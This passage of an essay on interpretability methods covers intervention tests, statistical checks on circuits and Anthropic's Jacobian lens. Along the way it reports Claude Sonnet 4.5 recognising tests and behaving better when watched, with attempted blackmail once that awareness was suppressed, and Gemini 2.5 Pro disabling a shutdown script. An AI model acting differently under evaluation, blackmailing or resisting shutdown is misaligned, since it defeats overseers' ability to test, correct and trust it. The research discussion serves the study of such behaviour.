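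This is a strong argument for practical tests, since the measure the field had been using could have kept improving without exposing the problem. The test also required no assumption about what the right explanation would look like.

The Google DeepMind team's leading positive example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector, a pattern of activity associated with being tested, by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. The team points out that this worked despite the researchers' highly incomplete understanding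 of the model, and that sparse autoencoders did no better.

The experiment shows that the 0% could not be taken at face value, but it is less clear what the 8% measures. Subtracting a vector may do more than remove the model's awareness of being tested, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out side effects a core difficulty. Several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, without making it attempt blackmail. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on the choice of vector, and a claim about how the model would behave outside a test needs more evidence than one successful intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a practical benchmark with no control and no estimate of uncertainty can also produce false positives. Researchers could add a control here by comparing the result with those from unrelated vectors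 of the same size.

Researchers can sometimes predict and change a model's behaviour without looking inside it. A Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a statement that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Their prediction that this would work could have failed, so its success is good evidence that conflicting instructions contributed to the behaviour. However, a model with some real tendency to resist shutdown might also comply with a firm enough instruction.

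A task can also test understanding directly if the researchers know the right answer. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. A false explanation fails such a test, even if it might be useful for something else. The drawback is that a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

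Critics worry about how the approach affects the rest of the science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls it "quietly broken" because it judges research by a chosen metric and can crowd out understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind's essay allows for curiosity but recommends that researchers set a time limit and then look for an objective test of their findings. That seems a reasonable compromise for a team with urgent problems, but it would be a bad rule for a whole field.

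According to the essay, a method can also do well on a proxy without achieving the goal. A lie detector that only recognises open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss every model that lies without writing such an admission.

### Predicting new interventions

The lie detector illustrates a wider objection to predictive checks, which is that a good predictor need not describe the mechanism. The rule "pick the name that occurs once" predicts GPT-2 small's answer almost perfectly without referring to any part of the model. The three-edge circuit includes parts of the model and is right most of the time, but probably for the wrong reason. No amount of success on ordinary prompts is enough to show how a model produces its output.

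Defenders of interventions have made this objection for years, and it is correct about predictions on ordinary inputs. But a researcher can also predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, and that prediction depends on getting the mechanism right. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, the model should answer harmful requests after researchers remove that direction. Google DeepMind includes such predictions among its recommended tests.

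The network with two copies of X shows why this works. The table compares its output with the predictions of the three possible circuits.

| Input and intervention | Full network | "A only" | "B only" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits make correct predictions on ordinary inputs. Only the circuit with both parts also correctly predicts the results of the interventions, so two further experiments are enough to reject the others. That circuit is the largest of the three, so choosing the smallest would have been a mistake.

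A similar test could separate two accounts of the Mary and John task that predict the same answer on the unaltered sentence. A researcher could force the name mover heads to attend to "John" instead of "Mary". If those heads copy whatever name they attend to, the score for "John" should rise. If the model mainly works by counting names, the change should make little difference.

Predictions of this kind concern both new cases, as the Berkeley group asks, and causes, as the defenders of interventions ask. Dropping an intervention from the test can never reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly, so researchers cannot make an explanation more certain by testing less.

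However, a high score on interventions can still mislead. Two different algorithms had a perfect IIA in the XOR network, and a flexible enough search can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't implement it. In that case the researcher has fitted the explanation to the interventions, so a high score on them doesn't show that the explanation can predict the results of new ones. A fair test would settle on the explanation first, including which activations represent which step, and then try it on interventions not used in the search. It would also repeat the whole procedure on a randomised control. If explanations of the control score just as well, the score is not evidence about the trained model.

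The choice of interventions also matters. In the two-copy network, A and B were obviously the parts to change. In a language model, two pathways may back each other up on some prompts but not on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem. The best available strategy is to write down the most plausible rival explanation and look for an experiment where it predicts a different result from the favoured one.

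Sometimes there may be no experiment that can distinguish two explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If two explanations agree about every intervention, either can be used to control the model, but a researcher who wants to identify the model's one true algorithm can only report both.

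## What can be required for a frontier model

A few well-chosen interventions may be enough to decide between two rival explanations. Finding an explanation takes far more work, and researchers must repeat that work to meet a stability standard. Whether it is reasonable to require this of a company with a frontier model depends on how much of the work its researchers can reuse and on what outsiders can check.

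### What exact scores cost

According to Méloux and colleagues, computing exact scores takes 2 × edges × prompts runs of the model. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.4 million runs.

The formula counts two runs for each effect, one with the edge patched and one without. But the unpatched run is the same for every edge, so a researcher can do it once per prompt and store the result. One run on each corrupted input supplies all the replacement values. That leaves 3.2 million patched runs and 200 others, about half the original number.

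The results form a table of 3.2 million numbers, with a row for each edge and a column for each prompt. To run a bootstrap, the researcher draws 100 columns with replacement, averages each row again and applies the cut-off. This takes no further runs of the model, whereas repeating the full procedure 100 times would take 640 million. Other changes to the study require more runs, because they need scores that are not in the table.

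| Change to the study | What the researcher can reuse | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over the same prompts | Every score | None |
| A different cut-off | Every score | None |
| Trying 100 bootstrapped circuits on 100 held-back prompts | The circuits | About 10,000 |
| New corrupted inputs for the same prompts | The unpatched runs | 3.2 million |
| 100 paraphrased prompts | Nothing | 3.2 million |
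| A retrained model | The prompts | 3.2 million, plus the cost of training |

Stored scores help only when each edge's score is an average over prompts. ACDC tests each edge after removing others from the model, so the researcher has to repeat the whole search for every resample. Where stored scores do help, they save a lot of time. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) timed 1,000 repeats of a search on ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, which took 1,007 seconds from scratch and 2.4 seconds with stored scores.

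For a frontier model, the number of edges is a bigger obstacle than the number of repeats. Each part can send information to nearly every later part, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. A hypothetical model with 96 layers of 96 heads would have about 128 million edges, compared with 32,000 for GPT-2 small by the same counting method. Computing exact scores on 100 prompts would take nearly 13 billion patched runs of a model much larger than GPT-2 small.

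Nobody can reasonably require that. But edge attribution patching can estimate the effect of every edge on 100 prompts in only 300 runs, however many edges there are. The researcher can store those estimates, bootstrap them with almost no extra computation, then measure the exact effects of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in another 100,000 runs.

This plan can miss an important edge if the approximation scores it so low that nobody looks at it again. Checking 1,000 rejected edges at random would reveal such mistakes only if they were common. If none of the 1,000 mattered, the true rate of important edges among those rejected would probably be below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 128 million is still 384,000 edges. Testing the finished circuit directly, by replacing everything outside it, is a much better way to detect missing edges, and it takes one patched run per prompt no matter how many edges lie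 outside the circuit.

### What outsiders can check

Most users of a frontier model can only send it text and read the reply, but they can still test what an explanation predicts about behaviour. If a company claimed that its model completes the Mary and John sentence by choosing the name that occurs once, anyone could write new templates, repeat both names and count the errors. They could also reword the prompts and send each one many times. If the interface reports next-word probabilities, they could also measure the gap between those for "Mary" and "John".

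Such tests can refute an explanation, but identifying which parts of the model produce the behaviour requires changing its activations. A control with randomised weights requires access to the weights.

Without releasing its model, a company could publish the table of effects by edge and prompt, so that anyone could run the bootstrap, move the cut-off and calculate how far the resulting circuits overlap. The table would reveal something about the model's design, which the company might want to keep secret. Readers would also have to trust the numbers, and the company would still have chosen the prompts. One remedy is for outsiders to write the held-back prompts and hand them over only after the company has committed to an explanation.

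### Random circuits as a yardstick

Several groups have tried to apply statistics to the interventions themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents an early set of tests. The table compares one of these tests with the method of Anani and colleagues and with certified interventional fidelity, which Asiaee proposed for claims about average effects. All three methods need access to the model's internals. The largest language model in any of the three papers is GPT-2 small.

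| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random circuits | With 95% confidence, the circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do | The random circuits are a fair comparison, and the prompts and replacement values stay the same |
| Certified circuits | With 99.9% confidence, most searches would still include the chosen edges after a limited number of changes to the prompts | The model, the search method and the cut-off stay the same |
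| Certified interventional fidelity | With 95% confidence, the margin of error contains the true average every time the researcher looks | Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the researcher samples independently from a stated range of prompts and a stated set of interventions |

Shi and colleagues began with strict tests of what a perfect circuit would do. It should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. Once researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should also matter more than a useless one. To estimate a useless edge's effect, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them.

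Two circuits that programmers wrote by hand into small networks passed all of these tests. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for completing a range of years failed all of them. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences failed only the first test. The manually discovered circuit for Python documentation passed only the last test.

Failing the first test is less serious than it sounds, because the test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit would fail if its gap between "Mary" and "John" were 0.01 logits smaller than the model's on every prompt, but it would pass if the gap were far too large on half the prompts and far too small on the rest.

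The first two strict tests would also be awkward in a regulation because a circuit passes when the data don't show a difference, so a company could improve its chances by using fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a wrong circuit would pass.

Their more flexible tests avoid this problem by requiring evidence in the circuit's favor. The researcher draws 100 random circuits and counts how many match the full model less closely than the proposed one. To show at the usual 5% level that the circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The Mary and John circuit did so even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the whole model. It is therefore far from arbitrary, although Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on how well it matched the model. They could remove about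 half the edges from the circuit for the year task.

When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from corrupted prompts, removing the Mary and John circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model. This is presumably because replacing everything gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some parts mixes signals from two prompts and can push the answer further off. The effect disappeared when the replacement values were zeros. A large drop in performance is therefore poor evidence on its own that researchers have found the right parts.

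Comparing a circuit with random circuits is one of the easier checks to require of a frontier developer. Running 100 random circuits on 100 prompts takes 10,000 patched runs whatever the model's size, although each run takes more compute on a larger model.

### A guarantee against changes to the prompts

Anani and colleagues start from the worry that a circuit would have come out differently with slightly different prompts. Suppose the researcher has 100 prompts for the Mary and John task. The procedure is as follows:

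1. Delete each prompt with a probability of 95%, which leaves about five.
2. Search for a circuit using only those.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Keep an edge if a statistical test shows that it would appear in more than 90% of such searches, rule it out if it would be absent from more than 90%, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The test in the last step corrects for the number of edges. Undecided edges do not enter the circuit.

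The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If someone replaces nine of the 100 prompts, a search can be affected only when at least one of the nine survives the deletion. All nine disappear with a probability of 0.95⁹ = 63%, and in those cases the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore change an edge's rate of appearance by at most 37 percentage points, and an edge that started above 90% must stay above 53%. With a tenth replacement, it could fall just below half. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

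r = ln(1.5 − τ) ÷ ln(p), rounded down

where τ is the required rate (0.90 here) and p is the probability of deletion (0.95). Adding or removing a prompt counts as a change too.

The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. The theorem states that the decision to keep an edge stays the same after any r changes, but the proof establishes only that a majority of searches would still include the edge. For example, if an edge appears in every search on the original dataset, and nine replacement prompts each cause the search to drop it, its rate would fall to 63%. That is still a majority but below the required 90%, so the same procedure on the new dataset would leave the edge undecided and out of the circuit. A second team with nearly the same prompts could therefore publish a different circuit without violating the guarantee that Anani and colleagues proved.

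Larger values of r can also mislead. For the year task, Anani and colleagues report a guarantee against 50 changes, with a deletion probability of 99%. With 100 prompts per task, each search would use only one prompt on average, and about 37% of searches would use none. An edge that appeared in all the remaining searches would reach a rate of only 63%, short of the required 90%. Certification at this setting therefore depends on how the software treats an empty dataset.

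The results on GPT-2 small are still encouraging. On the Mary and John task, a standard search needed 30% of the model's edges to give the right answer on every test prompt, while the certified circuit needed 13%. On a harder version of the task, with distracting clauses in the prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the standard one 85%. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of settings for each test, which probably makes these figures look better than they otherwise would. The 13% is also about 4,200 edges, too many for a person to follow one by one.

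A circuit can receive this kind of certificate without accurately describing the network. In the earlier example of a network with two identical parts, a search that always returned the same part would receive a perfect certificate. In the image experiments, the certified circuits scored 94% on a set of difficult photographs that the full network classified correctly only 7% of the time. A circuit that does so much better than the network cannot be a faithful account of how the network handles those photographs. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have had a perfect score on crocodiles.

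### Margins of error that survive early stopping

Asiaee's method takes the circuit or explanation as given and measures how well it does on average. Its margins of error stay valid even if the researcher stops testing as soon as the results look good.

The simplest way to achieve this is to divide the 5% allowance for error among all possible stopping points. The nth look at the data receives a share of 6 ÷ (π²n²), and these shares add up to one. This keeps the total chance of error within 5% but widens the margin of error. After 2,000 samples, the margin is about seven percentage points, compared with three for a researcher who committed to 2,000 from the start.

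The better version uses an imaginary gambler. For every possible value of the true average, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each run that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever turns one dollar into twenty is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out a value as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches twenty dollars. When scores vary little from run to run, the researcher can rule out wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's tests of Mary and John circuits, this version reduced the margin after 2,000 samples to about half a point.

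It also meant that the tests needed little compute. After 102 samples, Asiaee could state that restoring the 13 heads of one circuit recovered at least 90% of the model's preference for "Mary" on average. Each sample needs an ordinary run, a corrupted run and a patched run, so the test takes about 300 runs. A frontier developer could run that many for any circuit it intended to cite.

But a circuit of only three name mover heads reached the same standard after 110 samples. Both certificates can be correct, since both circuits recover most of the preference, but neither certificate shows which heads the model needs. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen quantity and cannot establish whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

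The choice of interventions can matter more than the margin of error. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer and tested whether the simplified network still behaved like the original when both received the same internal swaps. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The first figure alone would describe only mild interventions, so a standard should require companies to state how severe their interventions were.

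When researchers test many parts at once, the usual correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of tests. For 32,000 edges and a margin of five percentage points, this raises the number of runs the ordinary formula requires per edge from 738 to about 2,800. That is less than four times as many runs per test, but researchers must still do 32,000 tests.

Asiaee's method also allows sampling to concentrate on suspected failures, but this did not reduce the number of samples needed in a small comparison with five runs of each approach. Showing that a poor explanation scored below 70% took a median of 118 samples with concentrated sampling and 88 with ordinary random sampling. Showing that a good explanation scored at least 90% took a median of 3,800 samples with concentrated sampling and 1,217 with random sampling. Random sampling therefore seems a sensible default for the headline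 figure.

### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's own models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They claim that a language model maintains a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. They compare this to a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity to many specialised processes. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these representations to a deliberate plan, and the automatic processing to the control of posture and breathing.

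Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in the middle of the model into words. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would change its value at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J. To read a particular moment, they multiply the residual stream h by J and apply the model's usual final step:

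word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Norm rescales the last layer's values, W converts them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that h would make the model more likely to say, on average across many contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote the numbers, while the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

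The table lists what the researchers did alongside Anthropic's earlier attempt to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested.

| Evidence | The Jacobian lens | Awareness of being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to build the tool | 1,000 | One contrasting pair |
| Interventions | Suppressing the whole set of representations, removing those for particular words, exchanging the strengths of two words | Subtracting a steering vector |
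| Changes to the method | Counting only effects on the present word, freezing the attention patterns, averaging over other numbers of prompts | Several other vectors, and features from sparse autoencoders |
| Comparisons between models | A model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and two models trained to misbehave | The same model with and without the vector |
| Prediction | Training the model to voice ethical principles when interrupted will improve its behaviour when nobody interrupts | Misaligned behaviour will rise once the model is less aware of the test |

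The experiment on interruptions is the most persuasive, because its prediction is surprising and could easily have failed. If the model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for speech, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens, and removing their representations largely reversed the improvement.

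Another explanation is that practice in talking about ethics changed the model's character more generally, and the words in the lens were one sign of this. The removal experiment shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour, but a model might behave worse without its representation of honesty however it had learned to behave well. Researchers could test this by removing the same representations from a model that had improved through ordinary training. If its behaviour got worse by just as much, the removal experiment would be weak evidence for the silent-speech account.

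Gurnee and colleagues say that their qualitative results are robust to the changes of method in the table. This is the kind of check the Berkeley group asks for. To add numbers, researchers could divide the 1,000 prompts into 20 groups and keep a separate average for each. This would give them 20 lenses with the computation needed for one, and they could report how often the 20 agreed on the top ten words.

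Readings from the lens need more care when they serve as evidence about safety. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's answers, and words such as "fake" when the model seemed to recognise a test. But the lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and position. For a 200-token prompt and a hypothetical 60-layer model, that produces 12,000 lists, and the top ten words in each give 120,000 chances to find a word that looks sinister. A safety team should choose its warning words in advance and measure how often they appear in ordinary conversations.

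The absence of a word is even weaker evidence. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool but argue that it already uncovers a great deal of important structure. That is a good reason to use it for exploration, but it would not justify telling a regulator that a model had no plan to deceive because no word suggesting deception had appeared.

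For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited responses from several experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory behind the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to those questions. Reviewers who can prompt new work before publication are more useful than readers who see only the finished paper, but Anthropic chose these reviewers itself.

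Anyone can try the method on an open model. Neuronpedia, a website, hosts readings from several open models, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example. These replications can show whether the lens works elsewhere and whether other language models have a similar set of representations. Checking what the lens found in Claude requires running it on Claude's weights.
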